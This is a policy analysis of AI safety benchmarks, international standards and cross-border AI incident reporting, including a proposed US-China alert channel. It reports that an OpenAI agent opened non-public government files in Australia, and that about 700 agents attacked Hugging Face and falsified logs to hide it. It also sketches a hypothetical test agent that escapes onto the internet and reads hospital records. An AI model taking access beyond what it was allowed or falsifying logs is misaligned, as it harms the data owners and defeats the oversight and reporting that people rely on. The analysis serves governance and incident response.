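
China is building another set of its own safety tests. On 13 July 2026, a research centre led by MIIT, the industry ministry, invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark for generative AI, with applications due the next day. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

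The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with automated stress tests, including "fuzzing", or feeding a system many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Chen reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 has the same number of each, so the centre probably took its list from that standard. If so, the benchmark would test many of the same things more thoroughly but still leave out biological weapons and loss of control.

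The tests that MIIT's centre runs for jailbreaks and data leaks should be easier to compare with foreign work. CAISI tests Chinese models against public jailbreaks, and the evaluation network's 2025 exercise covered data leaks. If the centre published its attacks and scoring rules, an outside laboratory could try them on the same models.

The closest Chinese equivalent of the British and American tests is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on cyberattacks, weapons knowledge and deception. State-backed institutes such as this laboratory and CAICT would be better partners for a technical exchange than CAC, whose expertise is in regulating content. However, CAC would not have to use the institutes' results.

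### What ISO and IEC standards could carry

China could share test methods with other countries through international standards, without joining the evaluation network. Experts from many countries agree on the standards of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) by consensus. The drafters of China's mandatory standards already have to draw on international ones, so a Chinese standard could adopt a common test method from ISO, and the method could then be used in filing. European and American testers could follow the same text.

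Such a standard could require testers to state the model version, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the scoring rule and the uncertainty in the results. Each country could keep its own bank of questions about viruses or cyberattacks, so the standard would not need to contain any dangerous questions.

Existing standards are more useful for vocabulary than for testing methods. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of five American companies with ISO and IEC standards on managing risk. The standards define terms carefully, and under them an organisation should connect a test result to the likelihood and severity of harm. Company frameworks often don't state that connection, but they include capability thresholds and specific triggers for testing, which the standards lack. An organisation could follow the general risk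 standards closely and still not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

International standards are also slow to update. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every 3 to 12 years, while TC260 has been revising its framework annually. A standard that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date, but one that set rules for running and reporting tests would probably last longer.

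China's market regulator, SAMR, claims that China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the state newspaper Global Times. Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

The total of 78 is weak evidence of convergence on safety. Nearly two thirds of the standards are for particular sectors, and a standard for smart water management, for example, would not help test a chatbot for dangerous abilities. The newspaper does not list the standards, explain what "led" means or identify which bodies adopted them. Without titles and reference numbers, an outsider cannot tell how many are about testing or how many other countries use them.

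SAMR also says that China and several other countries have drafted guidance on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and data poisoning, which it calls the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. This is more relevant, but a proposal can fail or change a great deal before other countries accept it. If ISO members adopted a Chinese text, convergence would mean other countries moving towards China.

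### Secrecy, access and distrust

The most important tests are the hardest to share, because their contents can be misused. The questions in a test of whether a model can design a pathogen could help an attacker, and a developer who obtained them could train a model to pass. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues that evaluators should release enough for others to understand and trust a result. But according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute says evaluators may withhold sensitive weapons and cyber data, and details of successful jailbreaks.

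That is a sensible compromise between allies. It works less well when the recipient suspects the tester, because the recipient would most want to check the withheld questions. For example, China cannot verify CAISI's PortBench scores and would have to trust that the questions are fair.

Access is unequal too, because the leading American models are closed. American companies gave CAISI versions of some models with their system filters switched off so that it could measure their full abilities. A Chinese laboratory testing the public versions, with the filters on, might conclude that the models were weaker than they are. Full access would solve this problem, but the US government would be unlikely to approve it.

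Each side has reason to distrust the other's state testers. CAISI has official instructions to study "adversary" AI, and MIIT is responsible for promoting the industry its centre will test. An outside laboratory that both governments accepted could help, but it would face the same access problem.

### A first shared test

An American and a Chinese laboratory could avoid most of these obstacles by each running one harmless public test on the same two open-weight models, one from each country, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Neither laboratory would need secret questions or a company's permission. Singapore would be a good host because it already brings together researchers from both countries.

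The laboratories would first agree on the exact model files, instructions, computing budget and marking rule. Each would run the test without seeing the other's scores, then exchange full transcripts. A school-level mathematics test would be suitable, even though the best models now get almost everything right, because the purpose would be to compare the laboratories, not the models. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6 per cent on OTIS-AIME 2025, with a margin of 0.8, so two careful runs should differ by no more than two or three points. If one laboratory left out Z.ai's recommended instruction, its score would fall by 5 to 10 per cent, making the mistake easy to notice.

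In a second round, each laboratory could try to get the best performance from each model in its own way. The difference between the rounds would show how much the results depended on the testers' skill. The laboratories could then test jailbreaks, where Chinese and American work already overlaps, and only later cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, they could share scores and methods but withhold working exploits.

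There is some demand in China for safety tests that count in more than one country. The World Internet Conference, in a report written mainly by Chinese researchers, calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The report does not bind the government, but an official who wanted to approve a joint test could cite it.

Matching scores in mathematics would show the laboratories that they could run the same model in the same way. If they later disagreed about a cyber or jailbreak test, they could look for the cause in that test instead of suspecting each other's equipment or honesty. The matching scores would not show whether either model was dangerous.

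## Reporting AI incidents at home and across borders

Once something has gone wrong, officials depend on incident reports, in which a company tells a government that its AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The EU, California, New York and China all require these reports in some circumstances. But the reports go to each government's own authorities, and none of these laws requires a developer to warn a foreign government if the developer's AI has entered that government's systems.

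### Who must report what

China sets the shortest deadlines, in cybersecurity rules that took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply whether or not AI was involved.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
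| EU Code of Practice | Signatories of the safety chapter | The same, sorted by type of harm | The same | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
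| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | State authorities | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | CAC's provincial office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

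Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count rapid incident reporting as part of an emerging consensus between the EU and the American states, and think Chinese policy follows similar principles. They are right about the speed of reporting, but the rules differ more in what must be reported, because the Western rules start from what a model did and the Chinese rules start from what happened to a network.

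The deadlines generally run from the moment a company learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly may report months after the event without missing a deadline. Zhang and colleagues note that the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This provision is meant to remove one reason for companies to stay silent.

### Danger without damage to a network

The Chinese rules define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications on them, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be a fault or human error as well as an attack, so a company might have to report that a malfunctioning model brought down its service. A leak of more than a million people's personal data would be serious enough to report, as would a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan.

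The cybersecurity rules would probably not cover a model that deceives its testers or one that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because neither damages a network. The duty to report illegal content under the 2023 Interim Measures could apply to the pathogen case if the answer came from a service open to the public, but that duty has no deadline in hours.

TC260's emergency guide for generative AI, finished in September 2025, comes closer to covering dangerous models but is voluntary. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors. It advises companies to monitor prompts and answers automatically. TC260 took the ten categories from a national standard on cybersecurity incidents, which helps explain why they suit an attack on a model better than a model that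 behaves dangerously without being attacked.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues argue that China could prepare for these emergencies by requiring dangerous-capability evaluations and frontier safety frameworks. Without the evaluations, a company might not realise it had anything to report.

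California comes closest to requiring reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such deception. The model can be one used only inside the company. The EU Code calls for information about near misses only as background in a serious incident report, and its duties mainly concern models on the European market. China's cybersecurity rules cover incidents in a company's internal systems, but only those that harm a network or what runs on it.

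### The Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia described the incident as a breach of a government health data portal.

No reporting deadline would have started in June, because OpenAI did not yet know. The second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, which is longer than the five days the Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it could argue that reading some files in Australia was not a serious incident under EU law. California's law probably did not apply, since nobody was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. New York's law was not yet in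 force. Even if the Code did apply, the report would have gone to the EU rather than to the Australian government, which needed it.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows the opposite problem, in which the victim learns of an intrusion before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source four days later, according to the company's incident report. Nearly 700 agents took part, and VOA reports that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer relies on those logs to write its incident report, so even an honest company could submit an inaccurate one.

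### The same case with a Chinese developer

Suppose a company in Hangzhou tests an unreleased agent in June 2027. The agent gets onto the internet and opens non-public patient files on a hospital portal in Portugal. The company finds out on 10 August. It has no models on the European market, and it trained this one with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the laws in California and New York do not apply.

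| What happens | Who knows | Duty to report | Where the information stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The portal's operator notices an intruder | Operator | Under EU cybersecurity law, a warning within 24 hours if the incident is significant; under data protection law, usually a report within 72 hours | Portuguese authorities, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible |
| The operator notices nothing | Nobody | None yet | Nowhere to start |
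| The developer finds the intrusion in its logs | Developer | Probably none in China, because the damage was to a foreign network | Inside the company |
| The developer tells CAC anyway | Developer and CAC | No published duty to tell Portugal | In Beijing |

But if the agent runs on a powerful model that the company already offers in Europe, the AI Act would require the company to report a serious incident to the AI Office. If the company had also signed the Code, and the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, its report would be due by 15 August. The AI Office could then inform Portugal. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position on the Code, so a real Chinese developer might have only the Act's vaguer deadline.

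A Chinese rule on software flaws could also hinder reporting across borders. Since 2021, China has barred people who discover an unpublished flaw in a network product from giving the details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the agent had used such a flaw, the developer could warn the maker of the portal's software but might hesitate to tell the Portuguese government.

National computer emergency teams could informally fill some of these gaps. They belong to international networks and already exchange warnings about ordinary cyberattacks, so China's team could contact Portugal's. But China's team would first have to hear from the developer, and Chinese law probably does not require the developer to report the incident. China could fix this by requiring operators to report damage that their AI systems do to other people's networks.

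### How common reporting systems are

The World Internet Conference study of November 2026 found weak reporting arrangements in most of its 24 countries, not only in China. Its researchers grouped 22 indicators into six dimensions and broke the indicators down into 130 yes-or-no questions, which they answered mainly from laws and official announcements. They then graded each country on every indicator, from S, the highest, to D. An S or an A meant "relatively stable arrangements".

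Only six countries, or 25 per cent, got an A for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This required an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record of officials handling a particular case since January 2024. Seven got an A for exchanging warnings across borders, which required taking part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Countries that only belonged to a network of emergency teams got a C.

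These requirements make the study a better guide to practice than a count of laws would be. But they exclude general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, so China's four-hour deadline would earn no credit unless the text referred to AI systems. The researchers answered "no" whenever they found no evidence, which could penalise a secretive government that handles incidents well. The study gives no overall scores or rankings.

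Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The contributors included Chinese companies, the British Standards Institution, the French-based group SaferAI and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Everyone in the writing group came from a Chinese institution, so although the foreign contributors could challenge the draft, the writers were still partly assessing their own country.

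The study makes five proposals for coordination:

1. Make safety evaluations comparable, starting with joint tests and exchanges of methods.
2. Check whether companies keep their safety promises, by examining records, model behaviour and, eventually, hardware.
3. Connect incident-reporting systems and practise joint responses.
4. Agree on minimum rules for agents' identities and permissions, and release open models in stages according to their risks.
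5. Help countries with fewer resources to obtain, use and maintain safety tools.

The third proposal would help most in the Portuguese case. It includes specialist contacts in each country, agreed response deadlines and criteria for passing a warning to more senior officials. It also recommends common fields for incident reports, based on OECD work, so governments could exchange reports without identical laws.

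### What is known about the US-China channel

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal. The two governments announced one five days later. Leaving out export controls was probably sensible, since a dispute over chips could have delayed the system for months.

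The two governments then published almost identical descriptions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and China's State Council as promising one for "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

Neither sentence defines an incident. The news site Arab 48 (2026) reports that the White House document also names no agencies or procedure, and that Bessent had earlier mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, The Straits Times reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

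The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not visibly fill these gaps. Bessent's account, as AsiaOne reported it, was about human control of military AI and did not mention the channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even the military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. There is no public evidence that either government has sent an alert through the channel or tested it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works.

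Experts disagree about which incidents it should cover. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, who doubts that China shares American fears about runaway AI, expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian intrusion would qualify under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's.

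Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages and might be easier to accept. Triolo's would be more useful early in a crisis, when nobody knows how much damage an agent has done. It would also address a fear some Chinese experts have expressed. Tsinghua CISS warns that rivals could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and a Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China makes a similar point about malfunctioning systems. An unexplained intruder in a power company's network could cause that mistake even if no hospital had to close.

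### Compared with older crisis lines

| | Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | US-China military maritime agreement, 1998 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | National leaders | Duty officers in Washington and Moscow | Naval and air officers | Not announced |
| Purpose | Urgent messages in a crisis | Routine notices, such as missile launches | Preventing accidents at sea and in the air | Alerts about "AI" or "SI" incidents |
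| Agreed triggers | None; leaders decide | Set by treaties and agreements | Scheduled meetings, with agreed rules for encounters | Not announced |
| Regular use | Frequent test messages | Daily exchanges | Meetings twice a year | None known |

The hotline's designers chose text over speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave each side time to think. The later centres added standard formats, so an officer receiving notice of a missile test knew what each line meant. Text messages and standard formats would also suit AI incidents.

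The maritime agreement is the closest precedent between Washington and Beijing, and it shows how politics can interrupt even a technical channel. Its meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a line existed between them.

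The mechanism has recovered since then. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers from both sides met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, reviewed how well they had followed the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need the same kind of habit for AI.

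Choosing the right people to run an incident line would help too. Brookings says the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society thought the American side also lacked technical expertise, but both accounts imply that diplomats could not run the line alone.

The governments that set up nuclear hotlines control their own missiles and can know when one has been launched, but AI incidents usually begin inside companies. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major developers to report incidents. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement. California's emergency office may pass a report to Washington but does not have to, and the White House has not said whether such a report would reach whoever operates the channel. China's CAC receives many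 cybersecurity reports, but it would learn of a runaway agent only if a company chose to report it or the damage fell under existing rules.

### A report that reveals few secrets

Two rival governments could start with a one-page incident report. The World Internet Conference suggests three common fields: what happened, which systems it involved, and the type and severity of the harm. In an urgent alert, a government would also need to say whether the danger is over and what the other should look for.

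Here is how an American report might read if a company's agent had entered a Chinese hospital's computers.

| Field | Example | What the sender can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Began 3 March, 02:10 UTC; company noticed on 5 March | How the company noticed |
| System affected | Appointment server at a hospital in Wuhan | Details of unrelated incidents |
| Action and harm | Read about 40 files; no known changes | The contents of the files |
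| Likely cause, with confidence | Agent left a test; no human instruction found; moderate confidence | The model's name and the purpose of the test |
| Present state | Company stopped the agent and cancelled its credentials | How its containment system works |
| Traces | Network addresses, account names and times | Working exploit code |
| Next contact | Duty officer; update within 12 hours | Names of the company's staff |

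The traces are the most important field because the hospital can compare them with its own records. It could confirm the intrusion without trusting the American government, and it could look for damage the company had missed. It could not check the stated cause this way. An intelligence agency could present deliberate spying as a test that went wrong, so China should treat the stated cause as an unverified claim. Lying would still harm the sender, because it would have to reveal the addresses and accounts its spies had used.

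The governments could send this form whenever an agent entered a system in the other country without permission, even if the harm seemed small. Near misses at home would be harder to share, since each report could reveal a new ability or a weak safeguard. Starting with a yearly count of near misses by type, without company names, would be safer.

The two sides could test the form before a real incident. Each could send an invented report once a month, and the other could reply within an agreed time. The expert quoted by AI Safety in China has already proposed joint or parallel exercises. A few such messages would show whether the channel had staff, whether they understood the form and how long they took to answer.
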